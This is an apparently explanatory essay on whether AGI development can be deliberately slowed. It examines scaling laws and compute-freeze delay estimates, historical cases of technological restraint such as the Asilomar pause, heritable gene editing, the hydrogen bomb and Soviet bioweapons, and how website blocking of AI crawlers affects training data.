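# Can humans deliberately slow the development of artificial general intelligence, and is inaction a choice?

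## The argument that no one can slow AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, though some writers set the bar higher. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies are trying to build such systems, and many people who follow the subject think that no one can stop them now, or even slow them much. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, says the belief that superintelligence is inevitable is widespread and tries to refute it.

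Today's leading AI systems are large language models. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that developers train in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the network better at predicting what comes next. Developers call the remaining error the loss. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards good results on tasks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills this stage teaches.

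Training uses data and compute. The data is mostly text from books, websites and computer code, and compute is the arithmetic that specialised chips carry out. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, may take 10,000 or even 100,000 of these chips (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*).

The link between compute and loss is unusually regular, and researchers call such regularities scaling laws. A typical one has the form

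loss = E + k × C^(−b)

where C is the training compute, E is a floor that no amount of training removes, and k and b are constants that researchers estimate by experiment. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted curves of this kind to small language models, with a floor of 1.9. Because compute appears as a power, progress takes multiplication. If b were 0.1, halving the part of the loss that lies above the floor would take 2^10 times the compute, or about 1,000 times as much.

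Better algorithms and better data let a developer reach the same result with less compute. To count these gains together with growth in compute, researchers multiply the compute by the gain in efficiency and call the product "effective compute". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this measure in detail. A company that trains with ten times the compute, using algorithms three times as efficient, has thirty times the effective compute.

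Slowing AI development means lowering the rate at which capabilities improve while work continues. A pause halts some defined part of the work, such as training runs above a certain size, until a set date or until some condition is met. A stop, or ban, has no date for resuming. A single capable developer can defeat a ban by ignoring it, but a slowdown can have some effect even if some developers don't take part. If a company with a one-year lead holds back and its rivals do not, the most advanced capabilities may still arrive up to a year later than they otherwise would have.

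### Four premises

The case that none of this can work comes down to four premises.

1. The recipe is simple and widely known: data plus compute.
2. The rewards in money and power are too great for anyone to forgo.
3. If one company or country holds back, another takes its place.
4. No one can enforce restraint, or check that others are keeping to it.

If no one can slow AGI, it will arrive whether or not people act, and it is hard to see how inaction could be a choice.

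Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put all four into a single paragraph in January 2026, near the end of a long essay on the dangers of AI. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the idea of stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". The formula is so simple, on this view, that powerful systems almost emerge by themselves from the right combination of data and raw computation. If one company does not build them, others will do so nearly as fast. And if every company in the democracies slowed down, whether by agreement or by law, authoritarian states "would simply keep going". Given the economic and military value at stake, and with no real means of enforcement, Amodei cannot see how anyone would persuade them to stop. (The essay is about "powerful AI", a demanding standard: smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant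 fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies.)

Amodei allows for "a slight moderation", in which democracies could deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment for a few years, then use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. By September 2026, he was publicly calling for a slower pace.

Another version of the argument draws on climate change. On this account, corporations and governments control their actions much as people control their breathing. They can choose freely from moment to moment but can't resist an underlying need for long, and their need is for profit and power. Scientists overwhelmingly agree that climate change is real and very damaging, and a sizable part of the public has expected catastrophe for decades, yet this pressure has only modestly slowed the damage. Emissions would stop overnight if everyone were certain that the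 next part per million of carbon dioxide would end life on Earth, but nobody is certain of that. On this view, humanity applies extreme pressure only when it is nearly certain of a threat, and few people are nearly certain about AI. Some researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1 or even 10 per cent and still favour going ahead.

The comparison with climate change proves less than it seems to, because anyone who makes it accepts that pressure has slowed climate change, and whether pressure can slow AGI is part of the dispute. AGI development also involves far fewer people. Nearly every household and business on Earth relies on fossil fuels, whereas Borretti counts only two companies at the frontier of AI, both in the same city, spending hundreds of billions of dollars to push it slightly forward. That count is strict, but even a dozen companies would be few by comparison.

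People who build the models largely agree with the first premise. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Preparing that data takes a lot of work, though. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public model designs and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better designs, though Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for big models. Training can also be very expensive, with costs growing 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and many people who know how to build a frontier model cannot afford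 to.

On the second premise, Amodei writes that trillions of dollars a year are at stake and calls AI a "glittering prize". Borretti replies that modern societies have given up other valuable technologies, including nuclear power, out of caution. Borretti also argues that a superintelligence that escaped human control would leave its makers with no prize to collect. This second reply persuades only people who already expect to lose control, so it is limited by the same lack of certainty described in the climate comparison.

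How much the third premise matters depends on who is left to take over and how far behind they are. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, estimates that the compute needed to match a capability level some model has already reached halves every two months. The estimate rests partly on subjective weights and is at the high end of the literature. If it is roughly right, a company that drops out has followers close behind. But followers have advantages that leaders lack, such as being able to train on a stronger model's outputs, and they would have less to copy if all the leaders held back. Borretti argues that rival states could also see the danger, since if people in the West can understand why superintelligence would be a catastrophe, so can people in China. His argument concerns what China's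 government could come to believe, and isn't evidence of what it would do.

The fourth premise seems to me to be the one on which the others lean.

If states could check on one another, the second and third premises would mean that an agreement is hard to negotiate, but states do sometimes reach such agreements. Barnett says checking would require a ceiling on the compute in any one training run, monitored data centres to house all large clusters of AI chips, tracking of new chips from the factory onwards, limits on some kinds of research, and international verification of all these measures. Barnett thinks governments could still manage this, because a few factories make virtually all high-end chips and most of the installed computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Slowing development would require largely the same measures as halting it, so a slowdown would not be much easier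 to check than a halt unless governments accepted less assurance.

The tools for a slowdown are still only a proposal. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government in July 2026 to help build them in case a slowdown became necessary. Amodei's essay is less absolute about enforcement than its best-known paragraph. In a footnote, he describes export controls on chips as simple and says that they "appear to mostly just work".

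### How much later?

Taken literally, "inevitable" sets no time limit, and over a long enough time almost anything happens. Borretti proposes attaching a number of years to the word, as in "5-inevitable". The dispute is over counterfactual delay, which is how much later something happens because of an intervention. People who say that no one can slow AI are claiming that this delay is close to zero for every measure people could realistically take.

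A small calculation shows what the delay depends on. Suppose that AGI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's models, that training compute grows 4-fold a year, and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, and the wait is

log 1,000 ÷ log 12 ≈ 2.8 years.

If compute only doubles each year, effective compute grows 6-fold a year and takes about 3.9 years to increase 1,000-fold. If compute stays frozen, algorithms have to supply the whole gain at 3-fold a year, which takes about 6.3 years. The milder measure adds roughly one year to the wait, and the freeze adds about three and a half. Even the freeze only slows AI, since capabilities keep improving. The rates are illustrative, and nobody knows whether 1,000 is the right multiple.

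Measured growth in compute is a little faster than in the example. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval from 4-fold to 6-fold. Estimates of algorithmic progress are far less certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates around 3-fold a year, based on the falling price of running openly available models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for training, with an 80 per cent range from 2-fold to 50-fold. The table shows how many years a 1,000-fold gain would take across that range.

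| Algorithmic gain per year | Compute grows 5-fold a year | Compute doubles each year | Compute frozen | Delay from the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.6 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 50-fold | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The same freeze delays AGI by seven years in the top row and six months in the bottom row. Two people who agree about politics, chips and China could still disagree about whether a limit on compute is worth having, only because they have different estimates of a number that nobody has measured well.

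How fast AI would develop without a policy to slow it is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and training runs cannot grow faster than the supply of chips for long. Compute growth may therefore slow without anyone deciding to slow it, and that delay should not be credited to a policy that happens to coincide with it.

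The table also treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute, which is partly wrong. Earlier researchers had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from a small model, singly and together, and measured how much more compute it then needed. These innovations accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at a range of sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. By extrapolation, they attribute 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. So part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may come from a few old inventions that become more useful as companies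 buy more chips. A freeze would stop that part of the progress. If it lowered algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 2-fold a year, the wait in the frozen case would rise from 6.3 years to 10.

There are reasons to be cautious about this finding. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers), and Epoch AI's newsletter notes that the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude of compute and that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the distortion is probably small, because AI companies likely compare each model with a recent predecessor that used only somewhat less compute. In Davidson's hypothetical example, holding compute fixed lowers the measured gain from about 3-fold to 2.5-fold.

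Researchers also need compute to discover new algorithms, though often not much. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two well-known language models and found that developers could have made half of them under very strict limits, such as a cap of eight high-end chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise concludes that even the strictest hardware controls would not stifle progress. A freeze on compute would probably slow algorithmic progress without halting it, which is why Barnett's plan for restraint includes limits on research as well as chips.

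Past rates of progress may be a poor guide to the present. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A curve of loss against time doesn't show how much of the fall came from better algorithms and how much from more chips. If better algorithms caused the acceleration, a freeze on compute would now delay AGI by less than the older estimates imply.

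### What would refute the argument

The argument is a universal claim, so one clear case in which people deliberately and substantially delayed a technology under similar incentives would refute it. A delay caused by high costs or weak demand would not count as deliberate. A substantial delay has to last years, or at least a large fraction of the time that was left. For the incentives to be similar, the technology must have promised great wealth or military advantage, several rivals must have been able to build it, and cheating must have been hard to detect. The case also needs some evidence of what would have happened without the deliberate effort, which is usually the hardest requirement to meet.

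Much other evidence would weaken the argument without refuting it. If people held back a technology with modest rewards, that would show they can coordinate, but it would not challenge the second premise. If one country abstained while others went ahead, the third premise could still be true. A pause that lasted until its agreed end would show that pauses can hold, but it would be little evidence about whether a ban would. A company's promise to slow down is evidence of what its leaders intend, but it is evidence of delay only if a model arrives later because of it.

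A lack of counterexamples would not prove the argument either. Amodei rejects confident predictions of AI catastrophe because, he says, the people making them mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. The argument that no one can slow AI also relies on high-level incentives, and it deserves the same suspicion until someone checks it against past cases. No earlier technology matches AI exactly, so either side can dismiss the cases that count against it as too different. It is fairer to compare each case with AI on the features in the argument's premises: how many actors could build the technology, what they stood to gain, and whether they could see what the others were doing.

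## Earlier technologies that were slowed, and some that were not

The belief that AGI is inevitable often rests on a broader belief about technology, which Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, calls the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, if nobody pursues a technology directly, general progress will in time make it so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed".

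Bostrom's conjecture, like the word "inevitable", sets no time limit. He accepts that funding decisions can bring some capabilities sooner than others, and that the results for humanity may depend on the order in which they arrive. The only way of holding back a technology that would contradict the conjecture is a permanent ban on an important capability while the rest of science continues. So people could still slow or pause AI even if Bostrom is right. A permanent stop would be harder to maintain, because more people could afford to break it as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve.

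Bostrom's conjecture leaves open who would insist on building a technology that others had given up. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered an answer, which he called military–economic adaptationism. As *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) summarises it, economic and military competition constrain what happens on a large scale, even if everyone is free to make uncompetitive choices locally and for a while. A country can turn down a useful weapon or machine, but if its neighbours adopt it and grow richer or stronger, it eventually has to copy them or lose out. Over centuries the technology looks inevitable, even though people were making real choices about it all along.

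On this account, restraint should last longest where competition is weak, where the technology gives little advantage, or where rivals also abstain. It leaves open how long "for a while" can be, which matters a great deal for AI because a five-year delay would be trivial in Dafoe's long view of history but very large to someone who expects AGI within three years.

### Gene splicing

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in the laboratory of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught Mertz in a summer course, feared that the bacteria could spread cancer genes among people and urged Berg to end the experiment. Mertz gave it up (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins,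 and Its Commercial Fate*). By 1974 other scientists were asking for the materials to do the same kind of experiment, and Berg was "really shocked", according to Time's *Doomsday*. One laboratory had held back and others were about to take its place, as the third premise of the inevitability argument predicts.

Berg then tried a collective approach. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues asked scientists throughout the world, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), to voluntarily defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. For a wider range of experiments with animal DNA, they asked only that scientists think carefully before proceeding.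 The deferral would last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium on some recombinant DNA research, according to Berg's *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In late February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and decided, over some loud objections, that the research should go ahead under strict rules. This ended a seven-month pause, though a few experiments stayed off limits.

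In mid-1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines, and the pause in research became a slowdown. The guidelines set a level of physical containment for each kind of experiment, from P1, which was ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. They also set a level of biological containment. The middle level required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

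Berg thinks the pause held largely because the scientists doing the work raised the alarm themselves and acted before entrenched opposition could form. They also wanted to write the rules before somebody else did. The field was small enough that word of the letter spread through a couple of scientific meetings before it appeared in print, and waiting was easier because everyone knew a conference was only months away. Some Europeans suspected the Americans of setting up a "closed shop", in which the leaders would keep exploring their early results while everyone else waited, but they joined in anyway. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann reporting this suspicion. Congress never passed a law, but after 1976 there was a stronger sanction, because the NIH funded the vast majority of American projects and could withdraw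 the money.

The guidelines then loosened quickly, for two reasons that are hard to separate. The first was new evidence about the risks. Biologists came to agree that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was safer than they had feared. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists, also sponsored an experiment in which researchers spliced DNA from a mouse tumour virus into other DNA and measured how infective the products were. None was as infective as the virus's own DNA.

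The other reason was competition. At the end of 1977 France's main research body drafted looser rules, and French regulators approved an experiment with viral DNA in a P3 laboratory, though the American guidelines required the stricter P4. That December EMBO's executive secretary, John Tooze, pressed for weaker rules at an NIH hearing. The *New York Times* reported that European scientists were already doing studies that Americans could not, because the laboratories the guidelines required were not yet available. A joint workshop of virologists recommended lower containment a month later, and the NIH adopted most of the recommendations in December 1978. Cassata and de Chadarevian write that EMBO had used international competition as political leverage since the first guidelines were being drafted.

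American scientists were still waiting to do some experiments with viral DNA more than three years after the letter. The delay was longer than the moratorium, but it affected only a narrow class of experiments, and a laboratory in Paris got ahead in the meantime. The evidence and the competition both favoured looser rules, so this case doesn't show whether the rules would have stayed in place if the experiments had turned out badly.

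Commercial interest was also growing. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, naming as inventors Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, later broke the safety rules while racing to clone the insulin gene. Stanford had said its patent would help enforce the rules, but Yi sees little evidence that it did. Thirty years after the letter, Berg doubted that the Asilomar model could settle newer disputes, which involved more economic self-interest and deeper moral disagreement.

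### Heritable gene editing

Heritable gene editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that any resulting child can pass the change on. It became much easier after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR–Cas9, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point. *Trust in Science* notes that the early response followed the pattern of the 1970s: informal discussions, then a published call for a ban on some uses, then a large conference. The organisers of that conference, held in Washington in December 2015, said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

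Efforts to restrain heritable human gene editing had considerable legal backing, unlike the earlier efforts to restrain gene splicing. A 1997 European convention forbids changes intended to alter the genes of descendants, and about 70 countries prohibit heritable editing in some form. The US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it. Chinese guidelines ruled it out in 2003, but with weak penalties.

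In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that a woman had given birth to twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells. The fathers he recruited had HIV, but clinics already had a safe way to prevent them from passing it to their children. Several scientists in the United States knew something of his plans but did not make them public. A third edited child was born in 2019. That December a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a crime. A group of prominent scientists, including Berg, called for a formal global moratorium.

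Nobody else announced the birth of a gene-edited baby in the seven years after He Jiankui did. This is probably better evidence of deliberate delay than the Asilomar pause, because He's experiment shows what could have happened without the rules. By 2018 a small team with modest funding could edit embryos, at least crudely, and some parents were willing to take part. But the technique can make unintended changes to DNA, so many clinics would have avoided it even without the rules. Commercial interest has continued. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

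The ban survived partly because He Jiankui gained very little by breaking it. His experiment gave him no lasting lead and made it no easier for the next person to ignore the rules. A developer that broke a ban on AGI might gain a great deal, and the system it built could help it stay ahead.

### The hydrogen bomb and the Soviet bioweapons programme

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than many Americans had expected. The physicist Edward Teller and others wanted the United States to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic explosion sets off a far larger one by fusing light atoms. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its scientific advisory committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. All eight members at its October meeting opposed a crash programme. Six thought the country should never build the weapon. The other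 two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to join it in pledging not to build one. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, since a country would have to test such a bomb and others would probably detect the test.

The commissioners then opposed the crash programme too, by three votes to two. President Truman overruled them in January 1950. According to people in the room, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case the United States had no choice. In November 1952 the Americans tested a device nearly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and one of the modern two-stage design in 1955.

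American leaders never put the Fermi–Rabi pledge to Moscow, so this case doesn't prove that rivals can't hold back. Nobody knows how Stalin would have answered, though there are reasons to doubt he would have agreed. Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. By then the Americans also had a weapons establishment with an interest in the next weapon. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes how the success of the wartime atomic bomb project drew government and business money into science with military potential. The same paper cites the historian Alex Roland's argument that military technologies are not inevitable and that people can resist the forces behind them. Eight advisers and three of five commissioners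 did resist in 1949, but Truman overruled them because he feared coming second.

The superpowers agreed to ban biological weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. The convention commits its members never to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. The United States had already given up its programme in 1969, in part because President Nixon's advisers thought that germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. Much of the new work went on inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

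One aim of the Soviet program was to use the new genetic techniques to make dangerous bacteria that resist antibiotics. The Soviet government was setting up the program in 1973 and 1974, while Berg and his colleagues were asking the world's scientists to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance. There's no sign that Soviet laboratories were advanced enough to break the moratorium during its seven months. But if they had broken it, no one at Asilomar would have known, so the claim that it was "universally observed" covers only scientists who published their work.

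In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who suspected the truth could not prove it. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the Americans had no good way to show them otherwise. Later nuclear arms treaties relied much more on verification.

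### Technologies that nobody built

Four cases are a small sample, and these are famous partly because something dramatic happened. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has been compiling a much longer list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, which he introduced in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He has counted about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need much more research. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has used similar examples to argue for slowing AI.

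The list includes Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which no one built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. A Soviet committee cancelled an early national computer network. In the early 1990s, the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year effort to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. The list also includes Japan's Tokugawa rulers, who restricted firearms for some 250 years. Their case fits Dafoe's account well, because the country had largely closed itself off from foreign rivals.

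Maas warns that a list like this is likely to be too short. People remember new weapons and broken treaties, but a weapon that was never built gets little mention, if any record of it survives. People also tend to explain restraint away by assuming that the technology a government dropped could never have worked, and that the government would have raced to build it otherwise.

Some abandoned technologies really didn't work, or cost too much. Maas lists the electric car as a case of restraint, suggesting that it lost its share of the American market in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. Weak batteries seem a likelier reason. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and DARPA's thinking machines were far from ready. Maas says that real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion explains only a few of the cases. His list also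 can't show how common restraint is, because he looked for examples of it and left out the technologies that people went ahead and built. The list does show that people have often been wrong when they called a particular technology inevitable.

### Were the rewards simply smaller?

Sceptics reply that the technologies people restrained promised only modest rewards, while AI promises more money and more military power than any of them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a literature in which writers commonly treat AI as a source of significant strategic advantage, and some also cite national prestige as a motive, as it was in the space race. The table shows how the four cases looked to the people involved.

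| Case | Reward people expected | Could outsiders see a breach? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | Large but distant profits | Usually, because scientists publish | Seven-month pause, then rules that loosened within three years |
| Heritable gene editing | Modest | Usually, once someone announced a birth | Ban broken once, then stricter laws |
| Hydrogen bomb | Great military power | Probably, through tests | No restraint |
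| Bioweapons | Little to the US, much to the USSR | No | US stopped, USSR cheated |

At first sight, these cases support the sceptics. Nobody held back the hydrogen bomb, which offered the most power. Neither of the two successes meets the test for refuting the inevitability argument, because the gene-splicing pause was short and heritable editing, where the ban has mostly held, never offered anyone great wealth or a military advantage.

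Gene splicing doesn't fit as neatly, because scientists already expected it to be valuable. In 1974 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg said that it "may completely change the pharmaceutical industry's approach" to making substances such as insulin. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) likewise records that the techniques had no practical application yet but that there was every reason to expect one. The pause held because no one had to give up that reward, only to wait for it alongside everyone else. The gain from being first is what tempts people to break a pause, and it can be small even when the technology is very valuable. Many people think that the gain from being first in AI is very large. If they are right, a short pause would be much easier to keep if all the leaders waited together than if one waited alone.

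Bioweapons complicate the reply in another way, because the two superpowers looked at the same weapons and came to opposite conclusions about their military value. That value is partly a judgement, which governments can revise. However, Nixon could give up bioweapons because he had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and it's not clear what a country that gave up advanced AI would rely on instead.

The effect of reward is also hard to separate from that of secrecy. In the two cases where restraint worked, outsiders could usually see a breach, and the Soviet Union cheated where they could not. Only the hydrogen bomb case separates reward from secrecy, because the advisers believed a test would be visible and Truman went ahead anyway. That is only one case, and no one ever offered the pledge it involved.

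Maas thinks that restraint deserves more study but concedes that AI lacks several features that helped restrain earlier technologies. Abandoned technologies often had a long and uncertain path to any payoff, with nothing to sell along the way, or belonged to a single institution that could shut them down. AI companies have products to sell at every stage, and no single institution controls the field.

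Nuclear weapons are probably the best answer to the sceptics in Maas's survey. Between 31 and 38 countries pursued or considered a nuclear weapons programme, and most of them gave it up, although few technologies offer a state more military power. But those countries were deciding whether to follow others who already had the bomb, and they often had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them or press them to stop. Their restraint is good evidence against the third premise, that someone always takes the place of whoever holds back, but much weaker evidence about whether the leading country would ever stop.

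## How training data accumulated without a decision to build AGI

In each of the earlier cases, somebody made a decision. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, Nixon gave up germ weapons, and Berg's group asked biologists to wait. Most of the text that language models learn from came about without a comparable decision. People wrote encyclopedia entries, news stories, product reviews and answers to strangers' programming questions for their own reasons, and very few were thinking about AI.

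Common Crawl, a small nonprofit in California, gathered a lot of this text in one place. Since 2008 it has run a crawler, a program that follows links between web pages and saves copies, which it gives away. It wanted to give everyone the kind of web data that only companies like Google had, and supplying AI developers was never its main purpose. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) put the archive at more than 9.5 petabytes, although Common Crawl's main crawl engineer calls its share of the web "very, very small".

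Filtered versions of Common Crawl made up over 80 per cent of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025). The table shows how many tokens (words or pieces of words) some well-known models trained on. The last figure comes from The Decoder, a technology news site, and the others from Epoch AI.

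| Model | Developer | Released | Training text (trillions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 4.9 (estimate) |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | July 2024 | 16 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 2026 | 33 |

From GPT-3 to Qwen3, the amount of training data grew almost 100-fold in five years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI gives a faster rate of 3.7-fold a year for language models in general. The leading American companies mostly keep the figures for their best models secret, so the levelling off at the bottom of the table may not apply to those models.

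### From web pages to skills

Raw web pages make poor training material, so developers strip out menus, page code and duplicates, then choose what to keep. For FineWeb-Edu, a public collection drawn from Common Crawl, engineers at the company Hugging Face used a language model to grade half a million snippets for educational value, from 0 to 5. They then trained a simpler model on those grades, used it to score hundreds of millions of other snippets, and kept only text that scored at least 3, which is usually less than a tenth of the total.

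Pretraining on the filtered text gives the model grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help it predict what comes next. The model is then good at continuing documents but not yet a good assistant. If a user asks a question, it may produce five more questions, as though continuing an exam paper.

Developers correct this with human feedback. People write sample answers for the model to imitate, then compare pairs of answers the model produces. Developers train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer and use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning.

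Developers then train the model on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a maths problem or a programming task many times, and a program compares each result with the known answer or runs the code against tests. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. Someone has to supply the problem and a way to check the answer, but doesn't have to write out a worked solution.

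The raw text accumulated by accident, but developers chose to filter it, pay people to rate answers and spend heavily on training. The text might still have been a useful place to start for someone who wanted to slow AI, because every developer needed it and millions of other people owned it.

### Websites that withdrew their text

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. The convention dates from the 1990s, and compliance is voluntary. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would follow these files, and many sites soon blocked it.

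In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) tracked changes in the access rules of 14,000 web domains used in three public training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 were the collections' largest sources, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. They used an internet archive to reconstruct each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of the tokens in the collections came from sites that completely barred at least one major AI organisation. By April 2024, the figure was 5 to 7 per cent. Among the largest sources, it had risen from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent, led by news sites.

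No single developer lost that much, because a site counted as restricted even if it barred only one organisation. Among C4's largest sources, sites with 25.9 per cent of the text barred OpenAI's crawlers, while those with 13.3 per cent barred Anthropic's and those with 4.1 per cent barred Meta's. About half the text in the three collections came from sites whose terms of service restricted its use in some way, but most crawlers ignore those terms. Longpre and colleagues warned that if developers respected the restrictions, or courts enforced them, the loss would "severely hamper" the practice of training on ever more data. They expected robots.txt files to close off another 2 to 4 per cent of the text by April 2025.

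Later measurements show more blocking, but no collapse in supply. In September 2025 Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 10.6 per cent of the million most visited websites, and 25.2 per cent of the top thousand, barred GPTBot completely. The figure was 34.2 per cent for news outlets and 55 per cent for outlets rated highly for factual reporting. These are shares of sites, so they aren't comparable with Longpre and colleagues' shares of text. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a review of such studies, describes an initial surge of restrictions followed by slower growth. More recently, Andrews, who works for the web-scraping company Zyte, reported in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* that nearly four in ten of the world's top sites were closed to AI crawlers that follow the rules.

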